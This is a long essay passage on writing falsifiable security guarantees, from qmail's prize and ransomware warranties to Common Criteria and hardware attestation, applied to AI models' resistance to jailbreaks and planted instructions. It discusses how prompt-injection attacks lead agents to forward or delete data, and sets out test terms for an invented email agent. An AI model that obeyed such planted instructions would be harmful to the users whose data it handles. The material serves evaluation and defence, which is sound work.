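As Bernstein explains in *The qmail security guarantee*, he offered $500 to the first person to publish a "verifiable security hole" in qmail's current release. His example was a way for one user to take over another's account. He excluded flaws in the operating system and the network because he thought it would be silly to blame qmail for a system that was already vulnerable. He also excluded denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unavailable, because they affected every mail program.

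In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) doubled the prize and promised that "users can't exploit qmail to steal or corrupt other users' data." This claim is absolute, so a single working attack would refute it. He was more specific about a second program, djbdns. *The djbdns security guarantee* names past bugs in a rival program as examples of what would violate it.

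A group of qmail's supporters ran a separate contest, whose rules Sill (1997) published in *qmail Security Challenge*. Bernstein was the judge of his own offer, whereas a committee of donors would judge claims in this contest, testing each on a minimal installation that followed qmail's instructions. Sill also mentions that the bug had to appear on a system with public source code, so that Bernstein could rule out a fault in the operating system. Bernstein's page omits this condition. Nobody won, and the $1,000 in the pot went to the Free Software Foundation.

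### The memory limit that nobody had mentioned

In May 2005 the security researcher Georgi Guninski reported several flaws in qmail on 64-bit computers, which can give a program far more memory than older machines could. One was an integer overflow, in which some of qmail's counters went back to zero after reaching about 4.3 billion. An enormous message could therefore make qmail reserve too little memory and overwrite other data. A notice from the FreeBSD operating-system project quotes Guninski's finding that one of the flaws was exploitable on a machine with a lot of memory.

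Bernstein denied the claim. "Nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each qmail-smtpd process," he wrote. That process is the part of qmail that accepts mail from outside. In his 2007 paper he called Guninski's overflow the closest qmail had come to a security hole, but argued that the standard configuration limited the memory and therefore how high the counter could go.

Bernstein was right about qmail-smtpd. *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020), by the security company Qualys, reports that every qmail package the company examined limited qmail-smtpd's memory, to roughly 7 MB on Debian 10, a version of Linux. But none of the packages limited the memory of qmail-local, which delivers messages to users on the machine and which outsiders could reach by email. Qualys built an attack that worked on Debian's package with its default settings and let the attacker run commands as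 almost any user. Bernstein had given this kind of harm as his example in 1997.

Bernstein replied that he ran every part of qmail with a limit of about 12 MB and recommended the same to others. He did not pay this time either. Qualys (2020) told Guninski the next day that Bernstein blamed the operating system's startup scripts, which set such limits.

Guninski (2020), in *Short notes on qmail security guarantee*, objected that qmail's installation instructions never mentioned a memory limit. Solar Designer (2020), a security specialist who took no side on the prize, searched the files of qmail 1.03 and found no requirement for one. The guarantee page did mention memory, but Bernstein had apparently added that passage after the 2005 report, and it covered only qmail-smtpd. Qmail's home page even advertised "No random limits" for mailing lists.

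Guninski probably deserved the prize under the wording of the 1997 offer, because nobody who read it could have known that it depended on a memory limit. Bernstein did have a reasonable argument, since the attack fails on a machine set up like his, and Debian's package included other people's changes to qmail.

The claim was falsifiable, and Qualys produced a working attack, but whether the attack counted depended on an unstated assumption about how people would install the program. If Bernstein had stated that assumption in 1997, in a sentence such as "run every part with at most 12 MB of memory", it would have settled the argument in his favour. It would also have protected users, because the people who packaged qmail would have known to limit qmail-local's memory.

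An AI vendor could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it measures the 2% rate for its browser assistant on pages of up to 20,000 words, and an outsider using pages ten times as long breaks 15% of tasks. If the claim doesn't mention page length, the two sides can disagree about whether the outsider's result counts against it, as happened with qmail.

### Two ransomware warranties

Bernstein's prize was for whoever found a security hole, so a user whose mail was stolen would have received nothing. Some security companies now offer guarantees that pay the victim. Most cover ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so criminals can demand money to unlock them. Sophos and SentinelOne, which sell protection for companies' computers, publish their full terms.

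| | Sophos | SentinelOne |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ransomware encrypts much of the data on a protected computer, and the customer permanently loses data | A ransomware attack succeeds on a protected Windows computer |
| Payment | Approved expenses, up to $1,000 per computer and $1 million a year | Actual damages, up to $1,000 per computer and $1 million a year |
| Customer's duties | Perfect score on Sophos's health check, critical patches within seven days, regular backups | Nearly all detection features on, security patches installed, no restart pending |
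| Some exclusions | State-sponsored attacks, large-scale software failures, malware that an employee lets in by accident | Customer's negligence, malfunctions caused by other products |
| Who judges | Sophos, then arbitrators in London | SentinelOne's records must show the attack; California courts settle disputes |
| Payments disclosed in the terms | None | None |

These terms state the deployment assumptions that Bernstein left out, but they contain so many conditions that even a careful customer could miss one. If a customer has a 97% chance of meeting each of 20 independent conditions at any moment, it will meet all 20 only about 54% of the time. Attackers also tend to get in where a patch or setting is missing, so a company that suffers an attack is less likely than average to qualify.

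Sophos requires the customer to back up its data routinely, but doesn't pay if the customer can restore most of the data from a backup. A customer therefore qualifies only if it made the required backups and still can't restore most of its data from them.

SentinelOne's definition of ransomware excludes malware that a third party introduces "through a breach in the system's security". Criminals are third parties and often introduce malware that way, so a strict reading would exclude many ordinary attacks. A court might reject that reading because, under the same definition, ransomware comes from external sources.

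Cohesity (2024), a data-protection company, wrote that ransomware warranties are "intentionally designed to never pay out". In the same post, it offered to double the payout of any competitor's warranty. Elsewhere, Cohesity tells readers they have never heard of a vendor paying for damages after an attack. Cohesity is not a neutral source because it competes with these vendors, and ransomware victims rarely want publicity. The lack of reported payments could mean the products work, or that almost nobody meets the conditions. To show which, the vendors would have to publish how many claims they receive and how many they pay.

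A warranty may also end before the customer needs it. Daniel Woods, a researcher at the cyber insurer Coalition, argues that a vendor has little reason to keep a warranty going after "a quick splash in the press". Sophos can cancel or revise its warranty at any time with reasonable notice. SentinelOne can revise its terms but cannot reduce the payment.

### Paying for a loss without promising performance

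CrowdStrike's *Taking Protection to a New Level* (2018) introduced one of these guarantees by comparing it to ordinary product warranties, which assure customers that a product will "function as advertised". The later terms promised much less. CrowdStrike (2021) agreed to reimburse certain expenses after a break-in but otherwise supplied the product "AS IS", with no warranty that it would be free of errors. If CrowdStrike's insurer refused to cover a claim, the customer got nothing. CrowdStrike's current *Falcon Complete Warranty* offers up to $2 million but covers only ransomware, whereas the 2021 terms also covered data theft.

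Sophos likewise promises to pay after a defined event, without saying how often its product will prevent one. SentinelOne comes closer to warranting performance, because it promises that its product will screen for ransomware and pays if an attack succeeds anyway. But neither company warrants a detection rate, so a paid claim would show that the product had failed once without disproving any stated rate. In practice, both warranties mainly cover customers' losses. They resemble insurance closely enough that Sophos declares its warranty void wherever the law would treat it as an insurance contract.

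According to MIT Technology Review, SentinelOne offers its warranty to align its financial interests with its customers'. A vendor that expects to pay for failures has an incentive to prevent them, but the incentive is weak when the warranty pays $1,000 per computer and has so many conditions.

Deep Instinct (2021) came closer to a testable claim. Alongside a ransomware warranty of up to $3 million, it guaranteed a low rate of false alarms, with Munich Re as its partner. A rate of false alarms is much easier to warrant than a rate of missed attacks, because customers can count false alarms during normal use. They may never notice a missed attack, and the rate of missed attacks depends on who is attacking.

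### Why software licences disclaim security

Most software comes with no such guarantee. US sales law automatically adds some promises to a sale, such as a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, unless the seller clearly disclaims them. Software companies therefore disclaim these promises in their licences, often in capital letters, and supply the program "as is".

Software vendors have some good reasons to limit what they guarantee. In his 2007 paper, Bernstein imagines that programmers make one mistake in every N words of code and that a computer contains 10,000N words, which gives about 10,000 bugs, many of them presumably security holes. A vendor doesn't know where the holes in its own software are, or what else the customer will install. The same hole exists in every copy, so thousands of customers could claim at once. Sophos excludes large-scale software failures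 even from its capped warranty.

Disclaimers also protect vendors that could have been more careful. Buyers can rarely judge a program's security before they pay, and if it turns out to be poor, they bear most of the resulting harm.

### What two EU laws change

The Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, applies to most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must release such products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must also fix vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities starts earlier, on 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

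Manufacturers will also have to tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could create significant security risks. If a company sold qmail under these rules, the software's memory assumption would belong in the manual.

The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is hard to apply to a language model, because every vendor knows that some prompts will get past its defences. The ban depends on a risk assessment, so it doesn't automatically bar such models, but the Act sets no acceptable attack success rate. Many models that customers use only through a website fall outside the Act, though a model that an installed app relies on may count as part of the product.

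The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use online. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence, and the vendor can't exclude this liability by contract or reduce it by blaming the hacker who exploited the defect. Courts consider how the vendor presented the product when deciding how safe people could expect it to be, so a strong security claim could count against the vendor.

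Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm. If an attacker gets an AI assistant to delete someone's family photos, that person may have a claim. A company whose assistant forwards client files to a stranger has no claim, and its clients have none either if they lost only their privacy. For business customers, the vendor's contract therefore matters as much as before.

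### What carries over to AI models

Qmail's flaw was predictable enough that a judge could verify the attack by repeating it on the same setup. A model may resist an attack 49 times and obey on the fiftieth. Under Sill's rules, an exploit didn't qualify if the committee couldn't reproduce it. If an attack on a model works 2% of the time, a judge who tries it once will reject it 98% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, the judge needs 149 independent tries:

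1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 95%

The rules of an AI guarantee should therefore fix the number of repetitions and, if the vendor claims a rate, the number of successes that would refute that claim.

Bernstein released qmail 1.03 in June 1998, and Qualys could still attack a flaw in that version 22 years later, but a vendor can replace a hosted model overnight. Sill's contest disqualified any bug that a newer release had already fixed. An AI vendor that copied this rule could fix a flaw an hour after hearing about it and owe nothing. The guarantee should therefore cover the version running at the time of the attack.

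Sophos and SentinelOne impose so many duties on their customers because the customers run the computers. An AI vendor that hosts its own model can't reasonably make a customer's coverage depend on memory limits or patches on the vendor's servers. It can still set conditions for what the customer controls, such as which tools the assistant may use. It can also fix a flaw for all customers at once, whereas qmail's flaws stayed in distributed packages for fifteen years.

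The trigger in a ransomware warranty is harder to copy for AI agents. A ransomware victim usually finds out about the attack when the attacker demands money. A planted instruction that makes an assistant forward a file may leave evidence only in the vendor's logs, so the customer may never learn that it has a claim. A warranty for AI agents should therefore give customers access to those logs.

A cap per computer would also make little sense. The company in the earlier contract example lost $2 million through a single assistant. If that assistant counted as one computer, a $1,000 cap would limit the company to even less than the $60,000 it could recover under the usual contract. A better cap would depend on the assistant's access, such as how many client files it can reach or how much money it can spend.

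## Attestation in software security: forms, certificates and proof of what is running

An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party that a product, or the way a company makes it, meets certain conditions. Unlike a warranty, which pays the customer after something goes wrong, it may not promise the customer any money. Software buyers rely on three different kinds. Until January 2026, most companies that sold software to the US government had to sign a form about how they developed it. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security, a certification body confirms that a laboratory has tested a product. Special hardware can sign a statement about which program a server is running.

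| | US attestation form | Common Criteria certificate | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The chief executive or an authorised employee | A certification body, often part of a government | A chip in the server, with a key that nobody should be able to extract |
| What it asserts | The company follows certain development practices | One version of a product withstood attackers of a stated strength | The server is running a particular program |
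| What would show it false | Records or a witness showing that the company didn't follow them | A successful attack within that strength on the certified version | A server that runs something else but still passes the check |
| What follows | Possible prosecution or a fraud suit | The body can withdraw the certificate | If the check fails, the customer's device sends no data |

### What a company officer signs

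The form goes back to Executive Order 14028, which President Biden issued in May 2021. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the form as a response to the SolarWinds attack of 2020 and several smaller ones. Attackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, and the company unknowingly sent it to thousands of customers, including federal agencies.

In 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to use software only from producers that had attested to secure development practices. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, released the final *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* in March 2024. Producers of critical software had until June to submit it, and other producers had until September.

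According to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), the signatory must be the chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company. That person attests that, "to the best of my knowledge", the company consistently does four things:

- It builds its software in secure environments, with protections such as multi-factor authentication and regular logging.
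- It makes a good-faith effort to check the security of its own code and of components from other suppliers.
- It keeps track of where its code and components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
- It checks for vulnerabilities before each release and runs a programme through which outsiders can report them.

These promises are about process, so a company can sign truthfully, keep all of them, and still sell a product that an attacker breaks in an hour. An AI vendor could also sign truthfully without ever measuring how often its model follows planted instructions, because the form doesn't cover that.

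Some of the promises are easy to test with the right access, such as whether a build server requires multi-factor authentication. Promises that use terms like "good-faith" and "feasible" are much more open to dispute. Almost all the evidence is inside the company, except for the reporting programme, which any researcher who finds a flaw can test by reporting it and seeing how the company responds.

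The form handles new versions better than most AI system cards do. An attestation for a named product also binds the company for future versions, until the company notifies the agencies that its practices no longer conform. An AI vendor could promise to tell customers when a published attack success rate is no longer accurate. It would have to retest every version to keep that promise, because a model's resistance to attacks can change even if the vendor's development practices stay the same.

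A company that couldn't attest to every practice could instead list the missing ones, explain how it was limiting the risk and submit a plan to fix them. The agency could then seek OMB's permission to keep using the software. A company could also submit an approved assessor's report in place of the signature, but the agency had to keep the report from being posted publicly.

### The 2026 change of policy

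OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, criticised it as "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must now set their own requirements based on risk. They may still use the form, and Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) notes that the old policy's other resources remain available. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) expects the ad hoc approach to create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government.

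"Unproven" is a reasonable complaint, because the form lists practices that are supposed to make software more secure without stating a result that would show they had failed. Herley identified the same problem with security advice in general. But Vought's memo provides no evidence that the practices failed. As for the burden, CISA had estimated that each form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, but that covers only the paperwork. A company with poor practices would have needed far longer to fix them.

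The form's warning about false statements still matters to companies that sign it voluntarily, because wilfully lying to the federal government remains a crime.

### Illumina and the False Claims Act

Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

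Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed to pay $9.8 million in July 2025 to settle a False Claims Act case. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* alleges that the company sold machines with vulnerable software to federal agencies between 2016 and 2023, without an adequate security programme. It also alleges that Illumina falsely claimed the software met cybersecurity standards, including ones from NIST. No court ruled on the allegations, and SC Media reports that Illumina denied them and said it settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty.

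The Illumina case shows that a false statement about security can be expensive even if nobody proves that an attacker exploited a weakness. The allegations were about what Illumina did and what it told its customers, and the government's announcement doesn't mention a break-in. The case didn't involve the attestation form, which came out after the sales in question.

Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, brought the lawsuit and received $1.9 million, about 19% of the settlement. An outside researcher could have found a flaw in one of the machines but would have struggled to show what the company knew or how it ran its security programme. An insider is much better placed to show this, and the Act gives insiders a reason to come forward.

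The same could happen with an attack success rate. Suppose an AI vendor tells a federal agency that attacks succeed on 2% of tasks, although its own testers have measured 15%. An employee with the test logs could show that the figure was false without running any attacks. The government would still have to show that the figure mattered to its decision to pay, which would be easier if the figure were in the contract. Private customers can't use the Act to recover their own losses.

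### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

A Common Criteria evaluation examines the product itself. The developer pays a laboratory to test it, and a certification body supervises the laboratory. In Canada, for example, the certification body is part of the government, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Quality manual v4.2* makes it responsible for approving laboratories, overseeing their evaluations, and issuing and withdrawing certificates.

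The developer starts by writing a Security Target, a document that defines what the laboratory will evaluate. atsec (2024), a company that carries out such evaluations, explains that it should state which threats the product can counter and why, and that users should be able to understand it without hunting for other documents. Here is how the main parts might look for an invented terminal where employees enter a PIN to reach the company network:

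| Part of the Security Target | Example |
|---|---|
| Product version | Terminal software 3.2 on one model of hardware |
| Threats | A stranger guesses an employee's PIN |
| Assumptions | Administrators follow the manual, and nobody opens the terminal's case |
| Security functions | The terminal rejects wrong PINs, limits the number of guesses and records failures |
| Assurance level | How thoroughly the laboratory examines the terminal, and how strong an attacker it must withstand |

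The assumptions are where Bernstein's memory limit for qmail would have belonged.

The overall assurance level runs from 1 to 7 and mostly describes how deep the evaluation went, so a product at level 4 isn't necessarily more secure than one at level 2. A separate scale for vulnerability analysis, from 1 to 5, is the most useful part for a robustness claim because it defines the attacker's strength in points.

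### Rating an attack in points

Common Criteria (2022), the standard's evaluation methodology, rates the effort an attack requires on five factors and calls the total the attack potential. Its own worked example is a PIN terminal like the one above, and the last column of the table applies the same scale to a jailbreak.

| Factor | Points | Guessing a PIN | Experts find a jailbreak in six hours |
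|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 19 for more than six months | 1 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 8 for experts in several fields | 0 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 11 for closely guarded secrets | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 for unlimited, 10 for difficult | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **6** |

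In the PIN example, a user may choose as few as four digits. They must all be different, which allows 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 PINs, and the terminal bans the 14 simple sequences such as 3456 and 7654. That leaves 5,026. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses but resets the count every five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour. On average, the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

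That is more than a day but less than a week, so it scores one point for time. The attacker needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment. The methodology gives a total of 1, but it also describes the attacker's access as "easy", which should add another point under its own table, so evaluators can evidently disagree even about the textbook example.

A product fails at all five levels of vulnerability analysis if an attack that scores below 10 succeeds. To pass level 3, the product must withstand every attack that scores below 14. The threshold is 20 for level 4 and 25 for level 5. If a developer claims level 5 and the laboratory finds a successful attack that scores 21, the product fails. A successful attack at or above the threshold doesn't count against the product, but the laboratory must report it to the certification body.

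The setting can matter as much as the product. If the terminal required six-digit PINs, there would be 151,190 possible PINs, and guessing the right one would take about 52 days on average. That scores 7 points for time, so the terminal would still fail if nobody was watching it. In an office where someone would notice a stranger, 52 days of access would count as difficult and add 10 points, bringing the total to 17, and the same terminal would pass level 3.

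The jailbreak column is based on a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that UK AISI's testers found within six hours. If the testers were experts who used only public information and ordinary tools, the attack would score 6, and the safeguards would fail even the lowest level. If they used specialised attack software, it would score 10, just enough for the safeguards to pass levels 1 and 2. The true score could be higher, because the methodology also counts the time spent developing an attack, and the six hours may leave out months of earlier work.

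This scale was not designed for language models, and according to the methodology, its points are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for other technologies. The principle would still improve many claims about AI. A single successful attack scoring below 14 points would refute the claim "No successful attack scores below 14 points", and the claim allows for attackers who substitute money or expertise for time. Anthropic's prediction that Fable 5's classifiers would "hold up for several days" covered only time and expertise.

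The scale has two weaknesses that matter more for AI than for PIN terminals. One is that it omits success rates. The basic points don't reflect how much an attack relies on luck, though an evaluator can cite that reliance to justify a different rating. A planted instruction that works on one agent in 50 might look unimportant in a laboratory, but an attacker who reaches 10,000 agents can expect about 200 successes.

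The other is that the first attack may take a lot of effort while repeating it takes almost none. The scale used for smartcards deals with this by rating the discovery of an attack separately from its use on another card. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry group, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" in slides on adapting such ratings to connected devices, and notes that current ratings don't really consider attacks with several parts. A universal jailbreak might take an expert six hours to find and a layman one minute to paste, so an AI vendor should report the effort needed for each.

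### When the certificate goes out of date

Common Criteria certificates used to last indefinitely. Since June 2019, those recognised internationally have been valid for five years by default. This administrative limit has little to do with how long the product stays secure. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021), from the committee that manages these rules, acknowledges that a certificate is "technically valid" only when it is issued, because nobody can predict how attacks will develop.

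The developer can extend the certificate by having the product reassessed against the attacks known by then. According to jtsec's *I already have my Common Criteria certified product, now what?*, the certificate may be revoked if a vulnerability is found in the certified version before the five years end. PSA Certified, a scheme for connected devices, issues certificates with no expiry date but recommends considering renewal every year because confidence in them diminishes with time, according to its *Certificate Validity*.

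Any of these periods would be too long for an AI model. Gray Swan's stronger attacker made Anthropic's July coding result for Opus 5 obsolete in less than six weeks, and even the quarterly tests for an AIUC-1 certificate could have missed that for weeks.

Product updates cause a separate problem because a certificate covers only the versions and settings named in the Security Target. CCUF's *What happens when a certified product changes?* points out that the certificate stops applying when version 1.0 becomes 1.0.1. That would be unworkable for software with frequent security fixes, because customers would have to choose between a certified version and a repaired one.

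CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) lets developers update a certified product without always repeating the full evaluation. The developer writes a report on how a change affects security. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it adds the new version to the certificate's listing, usually without new laboratory tests. A major change requires a new evaluation, which IC3S (2024), India's certification scheme, describes as "detailed and costly". Developers therefore have a reason to present changes as minor. The process for minor changes also ignores any attacks discovered since the original certificate, so a newly listed version may never have been tested against them.

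When conventional software changes, an expert can read the changed lines of code and judge what they affect. Retraining a language model can change billions of weights at once, and no one can tell from the new weights whether the model has become easier to attack. The only safe rule is therefore to treat every retraining as a major change and repeat the tests.

### Narrow targets and slow evaluations

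Critics have long complained that a developer can get an impressive certificate by choosing an easy Security Target. In 2002 Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate. The evaluation used a standard set of requirements for organisations whose users aren't hostile and might make only casual attempts to break in, which is rarely the case for computers connected to the internet.

A certificate may also apply only under certain settings. A report from the US scheme, CCEVS, covers a product that processes requests for digital certificates. The developer, ISC, added an option to accept requests signed with older methods such as SHA-1, because some customers' other software still used them. ISC rated the change as minor, but the product meets the certified requirements only if customers leave the stricter setting on. A customer who turns it off is no longer running the product as certified.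 Similarly, someone who reads Anthropic's browser results and then uses Cowork without auto mode is not using the setup those results cover.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns buyers not to limit their risk assessment to the Common Criteria. It also requires every certificate to come with a Security Target and an evaluation report, so a careful buyer can find out what the laboratory left out. This makes a certificate more informative than a logo or an advertising claim.

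The cost and slowness of evaluation are harder to defend. A company that releases a new model every two months can't wait half a year for a certificate. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard for faster evaluations, which sets the evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task in advance. Every product therefore gets a known amount of testing, much as hour limits fix the length of a jailbreak search. A pass means that competent people found nothing serious in a set time, which is a modest claim that a vendor could afford to renew.

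### Why the customer needs to know which model answered

Certificates and system cards both report tests on a particular version, but the customer of a hosted model usually can't tell which version is answering. Without proof of what was running, outsiders couldn't refute either of OpenAI's connector scores for GPT-5.5, and a vendor can't easily show that a critic attacked an outdated version.

A signed build is the simplest form of proof. The vendor runs the finished program through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. If someone alters even one character of the program, the fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches.

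A software signature shows that whoever holds the key approved that exact file, but the file may still be dangerous. SolarWinds signed an update containing malicious code because attackers had inserted the code before the company signed it. A vendor could also sign a special version for one customer without telling anyone. This is harder if the vendor has to list every release in a public log that nobody can edit without detection, because everyone sees the same list and customers can refuse versions that aren't on it.

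Neither tool shows which program a distant server has loaded. Showing that requires protected hardware, often called a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. A chip takes the software's fingerprint as it starts and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the hardware. The customer's device then compares the fingerprint with the log.

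### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a working system of this kind, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop:

1. Apple signs each software release and adds its fingerprint to a public log.
2. The server's security chip allows only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server.
3. Before sending a request, the user's device checks that the server's attested fingerprint matches a release in the log.
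4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

The last step makes this attestation much stronger than a signed form. A server that fails the check receives no readable data, so the user doesn't need to notice a problem, hire a lawyer or prove a loss.

Apple also promises to publish the software for researchers to check for flaws within 90 days of adding a release to the log, or sooner if an update replaces it. A phone may therefore send data to a server whose software outsiders haven't inspected yet, though Apple can't later deny having used that software. 9to5Mac reports that Apple pays up to $1 million to someone who finds a way to run their own code on the system remotely.

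Users still have to trust Apple a great deal, because Apple designs the chips, signs the software and makes the phones that perform the check. An outside observer monitors Apple's inspection of new servers, and another company runs a relay that hides users' internet addresses. These precautions make cheating harder, but users still have to trust Apple's hardware.

Apple makes these promises about privacy. They don't cover whether its models resist planted instructions, and that is hard to test with the research tools. According to Techstrong IT, researchers can run the published software on their own computers, but with demonstration models. They can therefore study the software around Apple's production models, but not the models themselves.

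### Attaching a test result to the model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same kind of hardware to connect a model to its test results. The auditor loads the test program and its data into a trusted execution environment, and the vendor loads the model. Both are encrypted, so neither side can copy the other's secrets. The hardware runs the test and signs a record containing the score and the fingerprints of the model and the test. The record goes into a public log.

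When a customer later uses the model, it runs in a trusted execution environment too. The environment compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record that links the model, its test score, the customer's prompt and the answer.

This would solve several problems with today's system cards. A vendor such as Anthropic could keep its attacks secret, and the signature would still show that the score came from running them on a particular model. The signed answers would also help a customer whose assistant obeyed a planted instruction, because the vendor's logs would no longer be the only evidence. Schnabl and colleagues note that the system also guards against honest mistakes, such as mixing up results or deploying the wrong version.

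They built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | In protected hardware | On an ordinary graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Speed, in tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

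(A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.)

Running the model on a protected ordinary processor cost about 48 times as much as running it on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure is 21.7 times, but by their own prices that is the figure for an ordinary processor without protection. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from using the slower kind of chip. They expect that graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to as little as five times. At the time of their study, such processors couldn't work together on one protected model, which would rule out the largest models.

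### What the proof leaves open

An attested score is only as informative as the test that produced it. One of the three benchmarks consisted of potentially toxic conversations, of which 1.78% were jailbreak attempts. That would be about nine of the 500 prompts, far too few to measure robustness. A vendor that ran an easy static test in protected hardware would get cryptographic proof of a misleading score. The auditor could instead load a program that adapts its attacks, but it would need more memory and computing power than the prototype had to spare. Human testers would be harder to include because the design fixes the test program and data beforehand.

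The fingerprint also has to cover everything that affects the result. Schnabl and colleagues include the model's weights and code, but the vendor of a commercial assistant would also need to include its filters, standing instructions, tools and settings. The fallback to Opus 4.8 and the changed default setting probably both affected Anthropic's results for Opus 5, but neither would have changed a fingerprint of that model's weights alone.

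The proposal has its own loophole. If a model is too big for the protected hardware, the vendor may test a compressed version and deploy the original, with signed proof that the compressed version came from the original. The customer then knows exactly which model the vendor tested and that a different one is answering. Schnabl and colleagues treat the test as a valid approximation, but compression can change how a model behaves, and the compressed Llama model was less accurate in their own experiment.

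Protected hardware can also fail. Researchers have extracted secrets from such systems by measuring their timing or power use, and have tampered with their memory. Once a flaw is known, customers can stop accepting attestations from the affected version, but those they already accepted may have been false. Running the audit on hardware from several makers would help, since a customer could choose which maker to trust, but it would also create more places from which the model or the secret test data could leak.

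A vendor that finds all this too expensive could start with a signed public log of every configuration it serves, with dates, and have an officer attest that the log is complete. Customers couldn't verify the log themselves, but an employee or investigator with access to the company's records could show that an entry was false. The vendor could also no longer respond to a failed test by citing an undisclosed snapshot.

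## A robustness claim written out in full

Suppose a company called Tern sells an email agent, Mailhand, that reads a user's mail, sends replies, and files or deletes messages. (Tern, Mailhand and all their test results are invented.) Tern wants to tell customers how well Mailhand resists planted instructions, in terms that would let an outsider prove it wrong. Its headline claim is:

> Until 28 February 2027, a qualified attacker with 200 tries at each scenario will get Mailhand 3.2 to obey a planted instruction in at most 1% of scenarios.

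A scenario consists of a mailbox, a task from the user, a place where the attacker can put text, and an action the attacker wants. An outside laboratory has written 3,000 scenarios and keeps them secret. Tern publishes the following terms with the headline.

| Field | Terms |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Mailhand 3.2 as released on 1 December 2026, with its model, filters, standing instructions and default settings, all listed in a public log |
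| Surface | Emails, text attachments and calendar invitations in the user's mailbox, and email text that the user pastes into the chat |
| Attacks included | Planted instructions in any language, visible or hidden, in up to ten messages |
| Attacks excluded | Instructions inside images, users who misuse their own agent, stolen passwords, tampering with the model's training |
| Attacker | An adaptive program with 200 tries per scenario, which remembers its earlier tries and sees everything the agent does. It knows Mailhand's design but not the filters' scores. It must first break 80% of 50 practice scenarios on a reference agent without filters |
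| Successful attack | Mailhand sends, deletes, files or changes something because of the planted instruction, even if it then tells the user |
| Grader | A program compares the mailbox before and after, and two people check every success it records. It caught all 300 successes that the laboratory staged |
| Result | 0 of 300 randomly drawn scenarios broken, so the true rate is at most 0.99% with 95% confidence |
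| Cost to users | Mailhand failed 24 of 1,000 ordinary tasks, compared with 9 when the filters were off |
| Tester | The laboratory, for a fixed fee from Tern. It has no other business with Tern |
| Expiry | 28 February 2027. A new version needs its own test |
| Refutation | Seven or more scenarios broken in a fresh random draw of 300 |
| Remedy | Tern withdraws the claim and tells every customer within five working days. If a second laboratory also refutes the claim, customers get 20% of their annual fee back and may leave |

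### Choosing the attacks

Tern chose the attack classes based on who can reach the agent. Anyone who knows a customer's address can send the agent text for free, so indirect prompt injection is the attack customers are least able to avoid. Tern included pasted text because a model can be weaker against attacks placed there than against other attacks, as Opus 5.5 was.

Jailbreaks need a separate claim because the attacker is the customer's own employee and the victim may be someone else. Tampering with training needs different evidence, since we can learn little from 200 emails about who had access to Tern's training data.

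The exclusion of images is harder to defend. Attackers can hide instructions in a scanned invoice, and Tern excluded images only because the laboratory's program writes nothing but text. The headline would be misleading if an exclusion applied to the product as most people use it, so Mailhand leaves image reading off by default and warns customers who turn it on that the claim no longer applies.

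A list of attacks and surfaces can also suggest more coverage than the test provided. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, labels each study by the surfaces, boundaries and security properties it covers. It warns that several labels on one study do not mean the researchers tested every combination. Tern should publish the number of scenarios for each surface. If 600 of the 3,000 scenarios use calendar invitations, a random draw of 300 will include about 60 of them. Zero failures in 60 supports an upper limit of 4.9%, so Tern can't claim 1% for calendar invitations alone.

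### The attacker's 200 tries

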